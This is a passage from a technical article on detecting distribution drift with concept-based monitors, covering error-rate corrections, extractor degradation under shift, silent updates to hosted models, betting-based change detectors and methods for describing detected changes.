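p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. The labels have to come from the current window. In the scanner example, the current specificity of 0.90 gives the correct 10%, but the old specificity of 0.95 gives 16%, which would seem to confirm the false alarm.

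Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses such labels more directly. A person labels a random sample of the new images, and the team subtracts the extractor's average error on that sample from the measured frequency. In a sample of 200 images, the extractor would typically make 18 false positives and 4 false negatives. The net error is 14 images, or 7 percentage points, so the team corrects the measured frequency from 17% to 10%.

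*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for language models that grade other models' answers, which is statistically the same problem. It proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. For the scanner example, with 1,370 images read by the extractor and another 200 labelled by hand, its formulas give the following margins.

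| Estimate of the true frequency | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.8 |
| PPI | ±4.9 |
| Hand labels alone | ±4.2 |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 |

Ordinary PPI does worse here than using the hand labels alone, because the extractor makes more errors than there are devices to find. PPI++ avoids this by giving the extractor less weight. It starts from the frequency in the hand labels, then adds a fraction λ of the extractor's frequency in the large sample minus its frequency in the small one. The best λ in this example is about 0.39.

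With a margin of 3.5 points, the hospital can rule out a rise to 15% about four times in five. With PPI++, the 200 labels give about the same precision as 275 labels used alone. If the extractor had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, they would give about the same precision as 780. The reference frequency needs the same correction, but the hospital only has to label the reference images once.

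### When the correction fails

Reusing old error rates saves labelling but can bias the corrected counts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied the equivalent problem of using one set of error rates to compare two models. Any mismatch in the rates produces an error proportional to 1/J, so the error is largest for weak extractors. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the correction made the comparison less accurate than the raw counts. In a test on biology questions, the correction gave the wrong sign, with high confidence, for the difference between two real models.

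The same reversal can occur between two months of X-rays. If the share of X-rays showing devices rises from 10% to 15% while sensitivity falls to 0.50, the measured frequency is 11.75%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 9%, so the share appears to have fallen.

Correction is also impossible when the extractor finds almost nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked transaction conversations for defects and in one case reported none, which left nothing to rescale, whatever the true rate. With a sensitivity of about 0.2, a reported rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56%, though the paper gives this range as a rough illustration.

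Small samples cause problems even when the labels are recent. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to a film catalogue with specificity estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labels in each of two groups, and the interval for its corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to show which group was higher. Its labels also came from a separate audit, so the correction assumed, without testing, that the error rates carried over.

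Human labels can be biased too. In the recommender study, the labelling form showed the language model's verdict, which, according to the paper, pulls people towards agreeing with it. A hospital should hide the extractor's answer until the radiologist has given theirs.

### How extractors change under drift

There is good reason to expect error rates to change when inputs do. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study extractors that a team adds to an existing network after training. Such a team often learns the concepts from one labelled image collection and applies them to another. The paper adapts a known upper bound:

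error on the new images ≤ error on the old images + ½ × (distance between the two collections) + smaller terms.

The researchers estimate the distance by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. The old-versus-new drift detector uses the same idea, so strong evidence of drift is also a reason to trust the extractor less. The bound limits the error but doesn't predict its actual size, and an extractor may still work well despite an obvious change, such as a new border around each image.

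Schmalwasser and colleagues also examine extractors trained on labels from a vision-language model. Random mistakes in those labels can cancel out during training, but consistent ones do not. If the vision-language model always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, the extractor learns to do the same. A monitor would then show an increase in clouds whenever people uploaded more photos of clear skies.

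High accuracy on the deployed model's task does not rule out errors in reading concepts. Researchers have replaced meaningful concepts with random ones and still got competitive accuracy, because enough random projections preserve most of the information in an embedding.

When Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to bird photographs in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, the predicted concept probabilities became much more uncertain. This can affect a monitor that tracks mean scores without a threshold. If the average score for images without a device rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the overall mean goes up, just as it did when specificity fell. But a simultaneous rise in uncertainty across many concepts is probably a useful sign that the extractor needs checking.

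Some concept bottleneck models let extra information bypass the concepts to improve accuracy. In the study's main result, the accuracy of one such model stayed well below its normal level on noisy images, even after the researchers had corrected every concept. So a monitor could read all the concepts correctly while the deployed model still failed.

### SAID and the fit of concept labels

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that readable labels become less accurate on unusual images. Their method, SAID, looks for individual images that differ from a classifier's training data. It works as follows:

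1. Train a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers of a fixed image classifier.
2. For every class and layer, store the average feature values of the training images, μ.
3. For a new image, compute the feature values in each layer and their cosine similarity to μ for the class that the classifier predicts.
4. Average the similarities over all layers and flag the image if the result is below a threshold.

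The researchers used ImageNet as the normal data and tested two classifiers, a vision transformer and the older ResNet-50. For semantic shift (images of things outside ImageNet's classes), they compared SAID with seven other methods and averaged the results over eight datasets.

| Classifier | AUROC, SAID | AUROC, best other method | Unusual images missed, SAID | Unusual images missed, best other method |
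|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 92.4 | 89.4 | 26.4% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 30.5% | 29.3% |

AUROC here is out of 100. The last two columns use a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. SAID was clearly better on the vision transformer, but on ResNet-50 its AUROC was only 0.3 points higher than the best competitor's, and it missed slightly more unusual images.

Most of the gain on the vision transformer came from textures, handwritten digits, clothing and COVID-19 X-rays, which look very different from ordinary ImageNet photographs. On SSB-Hard, the most difficult dataset, SAID tied with the best other method at 72.6. SAID also had the highest average AUROC on both classifiers for covariate shift, such as blurring or other changes to the images.

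The researchers used GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, to name each feature from the images that activated it most strongly. They then had it judge whether the most active concepts fitted 200 normal images, 200 with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift. The concepts fitted the normal images best, and the gap between normal and shifted images was larger in later layers.

For a concept monitor, this is the same problem as the fall in specificity. A feature named "spiders on a spider web" may respond to something else when the images change, and a monitor would count those responses as spiders. The evidence is limited because the same model named the features and judged them, and was told to reject a concept only if it clearly didn't fit. That probably made agreement look too high in all three groups, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference between the groups.

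SAID flags single images, so its scores don't measure power to detect drift in a population. A team could build a drift test by counting flagged images, though Karmacharya and colleagues did not run one. At the 95% threshold on the vision transformer, SAID flags 5% of normal images and about 74% of semantically shifted ones. If 2% of incoming images were of new kinds, the flagged share would rise from 5% to about 6.4%. A two-proportion test would need about 4,500 images in each sample to detect that rise with 80% power.

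### How reliably sparse autoencoder features fire

People usually name a feature by looking at inputs that activate it, which doesn't show how many similar inputs fail to activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this on text by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asking it to write ten similar ones, and counting how many of those also activated the feature.

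Of 1,347 features that scored highly for interpretability, most responded to more than half of the new passages, but 82 responded to at most half and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that did not activate a feature as indistinguishable from its original examples, so the features had mostly missed passages they should have responded to. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million.

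These averages are probably optimistic, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when the text was shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. The study also didn't measure specificity, which matters more for the false alarms described above.

Some misses follow a pattern that could mislead a monitor. In feature absorption, a general feature such as "maths" doesn't activate when a more specific one such as "algebra" does. If users start sending more algebra questions in place of other maths questions, the measured frequency of "maths" falls even though the true frequency of maths questions hasn't changed.

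Features also change when a team retrains the autoencoder, and more training data only partly solves the problem. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared smaller training runs with one that used 500 million tokens, or fragments of text. For one common design, 2% of features closely matched the larger run after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the smaller runs rebuilt the embeddings nearly as well. A looser match from another design paired a feature that responded to medical topics with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

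A fixed autoencoder can also describe the deployed model less faithfully as inputs change. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that new inputs make a language model use different directions in its embedding space from those the autoencoder learned. They tested newer web text, financial filings and prompts designed to cause false answers. Their repair adjusts how the features rebuild the embedding but leaves the encoder unchanged, so every input still activates the same features by the same amount. This avoids an artificial jump in the counts but leaves any misreadings in place.

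*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested explanations of a fraud detector's individual decisions by replacing the five most important inputs in each explanation with typical values and measuring how much the detector's score changed. For a detector that was never updated, this effect fell by 9.1% over four periods. When the detector was retrained, explanations from the old version had 72% to 77% of the effect of new ones. The study used one dataset and one explanation method, and the explanations ranked columns of a table, so it is only indirect evidence about concept monitors. It suggests that explanations degrade gradually and that a team should regenerate them after retraining.

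### Silent changes to a hosted model

An extractor can also change when the inputs haven't. Many teams use a language model hosted by another company as the extractor, and that company may alter it without notice. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects how a system behaves for its users. The cause may be new model weights, a different safety filter, or a rule that routes requests to another model.

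Choosing a fixed version is sensible, but customers have little way to confirm that the provider keeps it fixed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. However, only 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned these probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's answers, which it compares before and after a possible change. The surest way to freeze an extractor is to run a model with downloadable weights on the team's own computers.

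The most useful check for a monitor is an audit set, a fixed collection of inputs that the extractor reads again every week. Suppose the hospital keeps 500 old X-rays, 50 of which show a device. If a model update lowers specificity from 0.95 to 0.90, about 22 of the 450 images without a device will become false positives. If the answers normally repeat exactly, even six changes in the same direction are significant at the 5% level. Hosted models often vary a little between runs, so the team should first run the extractor on the set several times to learn how many answers normally change. After a confirmed update, the team needs to rerun the reference data through the new version before comparing further.

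The audit set contains only old images, so it cannot show whether the extractor misreads images from a new scanner. A person has to check recent images for that. A quick way is to take 100 recent images in which the extractor found a device and count how many really show one. If nothing has changed, the expected count is 64.

| What happened | Measured frequency | Answers on the audit set | Share of findings that are correct |
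|---|---|---|---|
| Devices rose to 15% | 16.25% | Unchanged | 74% |
| A new scanner lowered specificity to 0.90 | 17% | Unchanged | 47% |
| A model update lowered specificity to 0.90 | 17% | More false positives | 47% |

The person checking the extractor's findings should also look at some images in which it found nothing. In the earlier example where falling sensitivity hid a real rise in devices, 66% of the findings would be correct, almost the same as before the change, but 200 images without a finding would contain about 15 missed devices, up from about 5. The measured frequencies are almost the same in all three cases, but the two checks together distinguish them.

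## Monitors that choose their concepts as data arrive

Even with an accurate extractor, a team must still choose which concepts to count. A short list misses unexpected changes, while a long one costs more and needs more inputs. No list can be complete, because people can refine a concept indefinitely. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, give the example of smoking status in hospital records, which a team could narrow to whether the patient has quit or broaden to substance use. They note that existing methods annotate hundreds or thousands of candidate concepts, and that a model can still mislead its users if an important one is missing.

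If a team picks the concept that has changed most out of 100 and tests only that one on the same data, it will get as many false alarms as if it had tested all 100 without a correction. Repeated checking causes a similar problem. Anyone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every input will eventually get a significant result, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, a companion paper to the monitoring study discussed below.

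A team can safely choose a concept from one batch of data and test it on the next. Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to every input. Their monitor uses all past inputs to choose what to look for, then tests that choice on the next one. A betting game combines the results and limits false alarms even though the monitor checks continuously.

### The betting game

Before each input arrives, the monitor chooses a *witness function*, f, which gives any input a score that should be higher after the change than before it. For restaurant reviews, f might be 1 if a review mentions ambiance and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor compares the new input's score with the average score in a *calibration set*, a sample of m earlier inputs that the team keeps apart from the stream. The return on the bet is

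r(t) = f(Xₜ) − (f(Z₁) + f(Z₂) + … + f(Z_m)) / m,

where Xₜ is the new input and Z₁ to Z_m are the calibration inputs. If 52% of the calibration reviews mention ambiance, a new review that mentions it gives a return of 0.48, and one that doesn't gives −0.52. As long as 52% of new reviews mention ambiance, the average return is zero. The same reasoning applies to any other question, so when nothing has changed, no choice based on past reviews can make money on average.

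Each bet turns a dollar of wealth into 1 + λr(t) dollars, where λ sets the size of the stake. Zhou and colleagues use λ = 0.5, so a dollar becomes $1.24 after a review that mentions ambiance and $0.74 after one that doesn't.

A monitor that staked only one dollar at the start would respond slowly. The bets break even on average, but because gains and losses compound, a typical dollar shrinks by about 3% per review while nothing changes. After 100 reviews it would be worth about 4 cents, and it would have to recover that loss before it could signal a change. The monitor therefore adds a new dollar before every input, a design that comes from *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022). Its total wealth is

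M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) × (1 + λr(t)), with M(0) = 0,

and it raises an alarm when M(t) reaches a fixed threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 300, λ is 0.5 and every return is 0.4. Each bet then multiplies the wealth by 1.2. The total is 1.20 after one input, 2.64 after two and 4.37 after three. It reaches 270 after 21 inputs and 325 after 22, so the alarm comes at the 22nd. Real returns vary between inputs, but wealth still compounds quickly once the monitor has found a large change.

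### What the guarantee covers

The threshold is also a lower bound on the average run length. The monitor puts in one dollar per input. If nothing has changed and the bets are fair, its average wealth at the alarm cannot exceed the average amount it has put in, which in dollars equals the average number of inputs. Its wealth at an alarm is at least 300, so the average number of inputs before a false alarm is also at least 300. Shin and colleagues prove this for any monitor of this type whose average return before the change is zero or less.

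For a hospital with 100 X-rays a day, a threshold of 300 could mean a false alarm every three days. To guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms, the hospital would need a threshold of 36,500. In the example with constant returns, this would delay the alarm only from the 22nd input to the 48th. The added delay is longer for smaller changes. If implanted devices rise from 10% to 15% of images and the monitor bets on exactly that concept, its wealth typically grows by only 1.2% per image, so the higher threshold would add about 400 images to the delay.

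The argument assumes that the monitor can subtract the exact average score before the change. In practice, the calibration set gives only an estimate. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds in the limit, as the calibration set grows, under these assumptions:

- The inputs are independent and come from one distribution until the change.
- The monitor chooses each witness function from past inputs in the stream alone, without using the calibration set or earlier returns.
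- The scores lie between −B and B, and λ is at most 1/(2B).
- The calibration set is a random sample from before the change, independent of the stream.
- The witness functions come from a family simple enough that the calibration averages approach the true averages for all of them together.
- A technical condition on the alarm times rules out rare but extremely long runs.

The theorem gives no minimum size for the calibration set. With 30 reviews, the estimated frequency of a concept whose true frequency is 52% is typically off by about 9 percentage points. If the estimate is 43%, a bet on that concept has an average return of 0.09 even when nothing has changed, and a dollar typically grows by about 1.4% per review instead of shrinking. It helps to bar the monitor from using earlier returns, because it then cannot pick out the bets that profit from such errors.

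Zhou and colleagues tested calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 inputs in simulations with 2,000 unchanged streams per setting. The average run length exceeded the target in every case except when the calibration set had 10 inputs and the target was 10,000 inputs, the highest tested. They therefore used 30 calibration inputs in their experiments.

These averages cover many different calibration sets, but a hospital has only one, which may be unrepresentative by chance. If 3% of reviews mention parking, there is a 40% chance that none of the 30 calibration reviews mentions it. In that case, a bet on parking returns 1 whenever a new review mentions it and 0 otherwise, so it can never lose. A monitor that kept making this bet with a threshold of 300 would raise a false alarm after about 130 reviews on average.

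*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method that ranks each new score against the same fixed reference sample. Without a correction, the method raised too many false alarms, especially when the sample was small. The paper's correction gives a guarantee that holds for most individual reference sets, but it worked well only with about 500 reference inputs. This is a reason for caution about using 30 inputs, but it doesn't test that case directly, because the method bets on ranks rather than on differences from an average.

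A monitor can also have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. For example, one that raised an alarm at the first input half the time and at the 599th otherwise would have an average run length of 300. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) describes such false alarms as "front-loaded". Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an exact betting monitor avoids them. With a threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t inputs is at most t/b, or 17% for the first 50 inputs when b is 300.

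This extra protection requires a limit on average wealth at every time someone might stop the monitor. Zhou and colleagues prove a limit only at the alarm, and only for very large calibration sets. In their simulations, however, a monitor with a threshold of 300 and 30 calibration inputs raised false alarms at about the same times as one that used the exact average. With only 10 calibration inputs, some false alarms came earlier.

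Exact guarantees are also possible without knowing the distribution of the inputs. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) describes a monitor that can learn its scores as data arrive and controls the average run length exactly. It also assumes independent inputs. The paper appeared a month before Zhou and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier monitor of this kind for a single stream of unstructured data, such as text or images. A concept monitor could probably use Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's method, and its guarantee would then no longer depend on how well 30 inputs represent the past.

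### How the language model finds concepts

The guarantee allows any way of choosing bets from past inputs, so the monitor can use a language model to suggest concepts. A bad suggestion delays detection but does not make the bets unfair. The procedure of Zhou and colleagues adapts one that Feng and colleagues developed for choosing the concepts in a prediction model. It has four steps:

1. **Keyphrases.** The model lists short phrases for each past input, along with synonyms and broader terms. For a restaurant review, these might include "crowded", "friendly staff" and "atmosphere". The team can use the prompt to say which kinds of change matter, such as the content of a clinical note but not its writing style.
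2. **Clustering and a provisional change point.** Software groups the phrases into 25 topics and records which topics each input contains. It then looks for the point in the stream that best separates two different mixes of topics.
3. **Yes/no questions.** The language model sees the topics that changed most, with typical phrases and examples, and turns them into questions such as "Does the review mention the ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?"
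4. **Annotation and selection.** The language model answers each question for every past input. The software uses the answers to estimate the change point again and keeps up to four questions.

The search for a change point in steps 2 and 4 favours sparse shifts. For each possible split into n₁ earlier and n₂ later inputs, and each small set of k topics or questions, the software computes

n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (d₁² + … + d_k²) − k,

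where each d is a difference in averages, measured in standard deviations after the software has removed correlations. It chooses the split and the set that give the largest value. With 50 earlier inputs and 10 later ones, the first factor is 8.33. A topic that moved by 0.8 standard deviations raises the total by 4.3, while one that moved by 0.3 lowers it by 0.25, so the software leaves it out.

The software then trains a logistic regression on the answers to the selected questions to distinguish inputs before the estimated change from those after it. The predicted probability becomes the witness function for the next bet. The monitor can therefore combine several concepts in one bet, and after an alarm the team can see the questions and how the share of yes answers changed.

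In an example from the review experiment, the largest changes included a fall of 21 percentage points in a topic about "experience" and a rise of 18 points in one about "atmosphere". Both estimates came from a short stretch of data, so some of the movement was probably due to chance. Two of the three questions already in use were near-duplicates about ambiance. The search can still find a change when questions overlap, but a reader might mistake two versions of one question for separate evidence.

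Zhou and colleagues use the language model on short pieces of text and do the counting with ordinary software. The alternative would be to give the model the whole stream and ask what had changed, but they argue that a long stream may not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and that models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs.

In their original procedure, Feng and colleagues show the language model only part of the data and check its suggestions on the rest. A monitor gets fresh data for this check automatically, because it places each bet before the input arrives.

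### The restaurant-review and bird-image experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on streams of real reviews and photographs, each with an artificial change. Each stream had 50 inputs before the change and up to 300 after it. Monitors that learned which concepts to track placed no bets during the first 30 inputs.

In the review streams, the share of reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The image streams used photographs of seabirds. In one set, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in another, the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%.

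| Monitor | What it looks for | Learns from the stream? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Answers to questions proposed by gpt-4.1-mini | Yes |
| Embedding | Any difference between embeddings before and after an estimated change | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Changes in 32 learned features | Yes |
| Ensemble | Average wealth of the concept and embedding monitors | Yes |
| Centroid | Distance from the centre of the calibration embeddings | No |
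| Informed-shift | Movement of embeddings in a direction set by a text description of the true change | No |
| Unrelated-shift | The same, with a description of a different change | No |
| Oracle | The actual difference between average embeddings before and after the change | No |

The oracle monitor uses information that no real team would have, so it serves as a benchmark for the others. The concept and ensemble monitors take more resources to run, so the researchers tested them on 30 streams for each change and the others on 100. When averaging detection delays, the researchers treated runs without an alarm as if the alarm had come at the end of the stream, which makes the slowest monitors look somewhat faster than they were.

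On the reviews, the oracle was fastest, followed closely by the concept monitor and then by the ensemble. The monitors that learned from the stream were faster than the fixed ones. Even the informed-shift monitor, whose description mentioned ambiance, was slow.

The ensemble detected both changes in the bird images fastest, followed by the concept monitor. For yellow bills, the embedding, sparse autoencoder and informed-shift monitors came next. For white crowns, all four learning monitors had similar delays and were much faster than the fixed ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this change was easy to learn from any representation.

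The language model usually found the right concept. Its questions for the bird images included "Does the image show a bird with yellow beak?" For white crowns, it sometimes generated a question about the opposite, whether the bird had a dark head or crown. A fall in the frequency of dark heads or crowns can be just as useful as a rise in white crowns.

The language model's questions also worked better than a text description of the change. The informed-shift monitor subtracts the embedding of a sentence about a typical review from that of a sentence about ambiance, then measures how far each review lies in the resulting direction. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard to write a description that works as a direction in embedding space. The comparison is evidence for asking a language model yes/no questions, but not necessarily for choosing those questions as data arrive.

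### Why the ensemble does well

The ensemble averages the wealth of the concept and embedding monitors. Shin and colleagues prove that, for exact betting monitors, an average of fair games is also fair, so the same threshold applies. If the embedding monitor has almost no wealth, the concept monitor's wealth must reach 600 instead of 300 to bring the average to 300. In the example with constant returns, this happens at the 26th input instead of the 22nd. The ensemble therefore usually raises an alarm soon after the faster of its two monitors, and the team doesn't need to know beforehand which one that will be.

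This small delay fits the ensemble's second place on the reviews. Its first place on the bird images is more surprising, because it beat both monitors it combines. It probably did so because neither monitor was the faster one on every stream. Suppose the concept monitor needs 20 images in half the streams and 60 in the rest, while the embedding monitor does the reverse. Each has an average delay of 40 images, but an ensemble that raises an alarm a few images after the faster one has an average delay of about 24. Both monitors can also contribute to an alarm. If one has a wealth of 250 and the other 400, the ensemble has 325 and raises an alarm.

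Zhou and colleagues describe the ensemble as a hedge between readable changes and changes that are easier to detect in embeddings. Their trial on clinical notes, where embeddings revealed changes faster, shows why the hedge is useful. But when the embedding monitor supplies most of the wealth, the displayed concepts may not explain the alarm, so a team should check each monitor's wealth separately.

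### What the comparisons leave open

The changes were so large that almost any suitable method could easily detect them. The table shows how fast wealth would typically grow if a monitor bet directly on the right concept from the start, with λ = 0.5. It also gives the sample size that a monitor with a fixed list of 100 concepts would need for 80% power, with a Bonferroni correction and a 5% false alarm rate. Both calculations assume that the extractor makes no mistakes.

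| Change | Typical growth in wealth per input | Inputs needed in each sample with a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiance, 52% to 88% | 17% | 59 |
| Yellow bills, 17% to 64% | 21% | 39 |
| White crowns, 30% to 95% | 32% | 19 |
| Implanted devices, 10% to 15% | 1.2% | 1,633 |

A standard batch test on a long list could therefore have found any of the three experimental changes with a few dozen inputs, if the list included the right concept. Ambiance is an obvious concept to list for restaurant reviews. For the much smaller rise in devices, the language model would have to identify the right topic from differences that chance could easily produce. The experiments provide no evidence about how well it would do this.

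Zhou and colleagues did not compare their monitor with one that applies standard tests to a fixed concept list. They chose to learn concepts because teams usually cannot predict future changes, and they note that earlier readable methods, such as that of Wijaya and colleagues, require a list in advance. They also left out betting monitors with a fixed witness function, because these are generally more conservative than the fixed monitors they included. In their simulations, such monitors did run much longer than necessary before a false alarm.

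These are reasonable grounds for developing a new method, but its main benefit remains unmeasured. Testing it against a monitor with a fixed question about ambiance would have shown how much time the search adds when the team guesses correctly. Giving that monitor a list of other questions instead would have shown how much the search helps when the team guesses wrong.

The fixed monitors may also have been weak baselines. All four use a method from *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), which ranks each new score among all earlier ones and bets that the ranks are not evenly spread. After a change, the new inputs join the comparison set and gradually come to look normal, which Shaer and colleagues call contamination. In these streams, the comparison set held about 65 inputs when the change occurred, so after another 65, half of it came from after the change. A longer period before the change would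 have slowed the contamination.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that standard versions of this ranking method can be slow. In one of their examples, the delay grows with the square root of the required average run length, while the best possible delay grows only with its logarithm. But the method's slowness doesn't explain all of the results. The oracle monitor used the same method and was the fastest on the reviews, so choosing a good direction also mattered.

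The result for the sparse autoencoder is also hard to generalise to other sparse autoencoders used for monitoring. It had only 32 features, so it could represent far fewer distinctions than an autoencoder with thousands, and for the bird images Zhou and colleagues trained it on only 915 photographs. A larger one trained on more data might have had a feature that matched yellow bills more closely.

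The most important gap is that Zhou and colleagues did not report a false alarm test for the concept monitor. They ran the embedding and sparse autoencoder monitors on 100 unchanged streams for each setting, and the average run lengths were consistent with the target or longer. They argue that the concept monitor must behave similarly because it uses the same classifier, calibration method and recursion. The language model only chooses the features, based on past inputs, and annotates new and calibration inputs in the same way.

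This argument would be convincing with a very large calibration set, because the theorem covers any suitable choice of features. With 30 calibration inputs, the evidence comes from experiments, and their results may depend on which features are used. The concept monitor might select a rare concept, like parking in the earlier example, that is absent from the calibration set. Running the monitor on unchanged streams would show whether this happens often enough to cause trouble.

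The streams were also simpler than most real ones. Each change was sudden and came after only 50 inputs. A gradual change has no single change point for the monitor to estimate. The experimenters also drew the inputs at random from fixed pools, but real reviews may come in bursts after a holiday or a news story, which violates the assumption that inputs are independent. There is good evidence that the method can find a large, sudden change in a nameable property, but its performance in other conditions remains uncertain.

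### Running costs

The median cost was $3.42 for a yellow-bill stream and $1.64 for a white-crown stream, compared with $2.26 for a review stream. Processing a stream took a median of 27 minutes and ranged from 11 minutes to 1.8 hours. At these prices, testing the concept monitor on 100 unchanged streams of similar length would have cost a few hundred dollars per setting.

Longer streams could require many more language model answers per input. Whenever the model proposes a question, it has to answer it for all past inputs and for the calibration set. Each question takes up to 380 answers at the end of a review stream, but would take more than 10,000 after 10,000 inputs. A team could reduce this number by searching only recent inputs, such as the last 500. The guarantee would still apply because the monitor would choose its bets from past data, but the monitor might take longer to find a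 slow change. The embedding monitor doesn't need these answers, so a service with millions of inputs could run it on everything and use the concept monitor on a random sample.

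## Describing a change after a standard detector has raised an alarm

A team can also limit its spending on a language model by detecting drift with a standard embedding detector and using readable concepts only after an alarm. For example, a hospital could run a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on its X-ray embeddings every week. When the test raises an alarm, a second method compares the old and new images and describes the difference in words, such as "more images show an implanted device".

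According to the literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a team might want to describe a change after an alarm because drift tests often provide little information about its cause. Poorly explained alerts can also contribute to alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alarms.

### What the first detector determines

The second stage starts only after an alarm, so it cannot change the first detector's power or false alarm rate. If the MMD test has a false alarm rate of 5%, so does the two-stage system, however unreliable its descriptions are. If concepts trigger the alarm instead, a misread concept can cause a false alarm.

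Running the second stage only after an alarm also takes far fewer answers from a language model than running it on every image. Suppose the model answers 50 questions about each of 700 new images and 700 old ones after each alarm. With four alarms a year, that takes 280,000 answers. Asking the same questions about all 36,500 images that arrive in a year would take about 1.8 million.

However, the second stage never describes a change that the first detector misses. In the earlier idealised example, the sum-of-squares test missed a large shift in one of 100 concepts half the time. A two-stage system built on that test would produce no description in those cases.

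A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate produces two or three false alarms a year, and a language model asked what changed will usually describe a change even when the alarm is false. A plausible description can make a false alarm more convincing than the detector's distance statistic alone would.

### Proposing and verifying descriptions

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) developed a two-part method that later systems have adapted. One language model, the proposer, suggests descriptions after seeing a few texts from each set. Another, the verifier, checks the suggestions on more texts. The method has four steps:

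1. Train a classifier to distinguish the two sets, and use it to find the most distinctive texts in each.
2. Show GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, five texts from each set and ask how the second group differs. Repeat this with different samples, some distinctive and some random, to get 60 descriptions.
3. Draw 400 random pairs, each with one text from either set, and have the verifier judge whether each description fits one text better than the other.
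4. Rank the descriptions by score and keep the top five.

Let V(a, b) be 1 if the verifier judges that a description fits text a better than text b, and 0 otherwise. For a new text x₁ and an old text x₀, the score is the average over all pairs of

½ × (V(x₁, x₀) − V(x₀, x₁) + 1).

A score of 1 means the description always fits the new text better, and 0.5 means it fits neither set better. If the description is a yes/no property and the verifier makes no mistakes, the expected score is ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the concept's frequencies in the new and old sets. The verifier is therefore estimating a change in concept frequency. A rise in the frequency of implanted devices from 10% to 15% would give an expected score of only 0.525.

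Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 54 text classification tasks for which people had already described one of the classes. They compared its top five descriptions with the human ones, without knowing which version of the system had produced them.

| Proposer | Verifier used? | Same meaning as a human description | Same or close meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, not fine-tuned | No | 7% | 7% |
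| Smaller GPT-3, not fine-tuned | Yes | 20% | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, fine-tuned | Yes | 41% | 61% |
| Larger GPT-3, fine-tuned | Yes | 57% | 76% |

Adding the verifier raised the share of close matches from 7% to 31%, and fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 61%. The larger model reached 76%. Some of the remaining mismatches may not have been errors, because the human descriptions were not always the best. For example, researchers had been using one dataset to study subjective language, but the system correctly found that the dataset contrasted film reviews with plot summaries.

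These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time and newer models can take many more examples. Choosing distinctive examples first still makes sense, because most drift is harder to describe than the benchmark. The benchmark compared different classes of text, whereas old and new inputs usually overlap heavily. If devices appear in 15% of new X-rays, five random new images will include none 44% of the time. Twenty new images would include three with devices on average, compared with two in 20 old ones, and a proposer could easily miss that difference.

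### From text to images

Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022), in *GSCLIP*, applied the same idea to photographs. Their system builds candidate descriptions from dataset labels and from sentences completed by the language model GPT-2, then ranks them with CLIP. To score "a photo of a cat with grass", it subtracts the embedding of "a photo of a cat without grass" from the embedding of that description and measures how far each image lies along the resulting direction. It compares the averages for the two sets of images with a t-test and lists the descriptions with the smallest p-values first.

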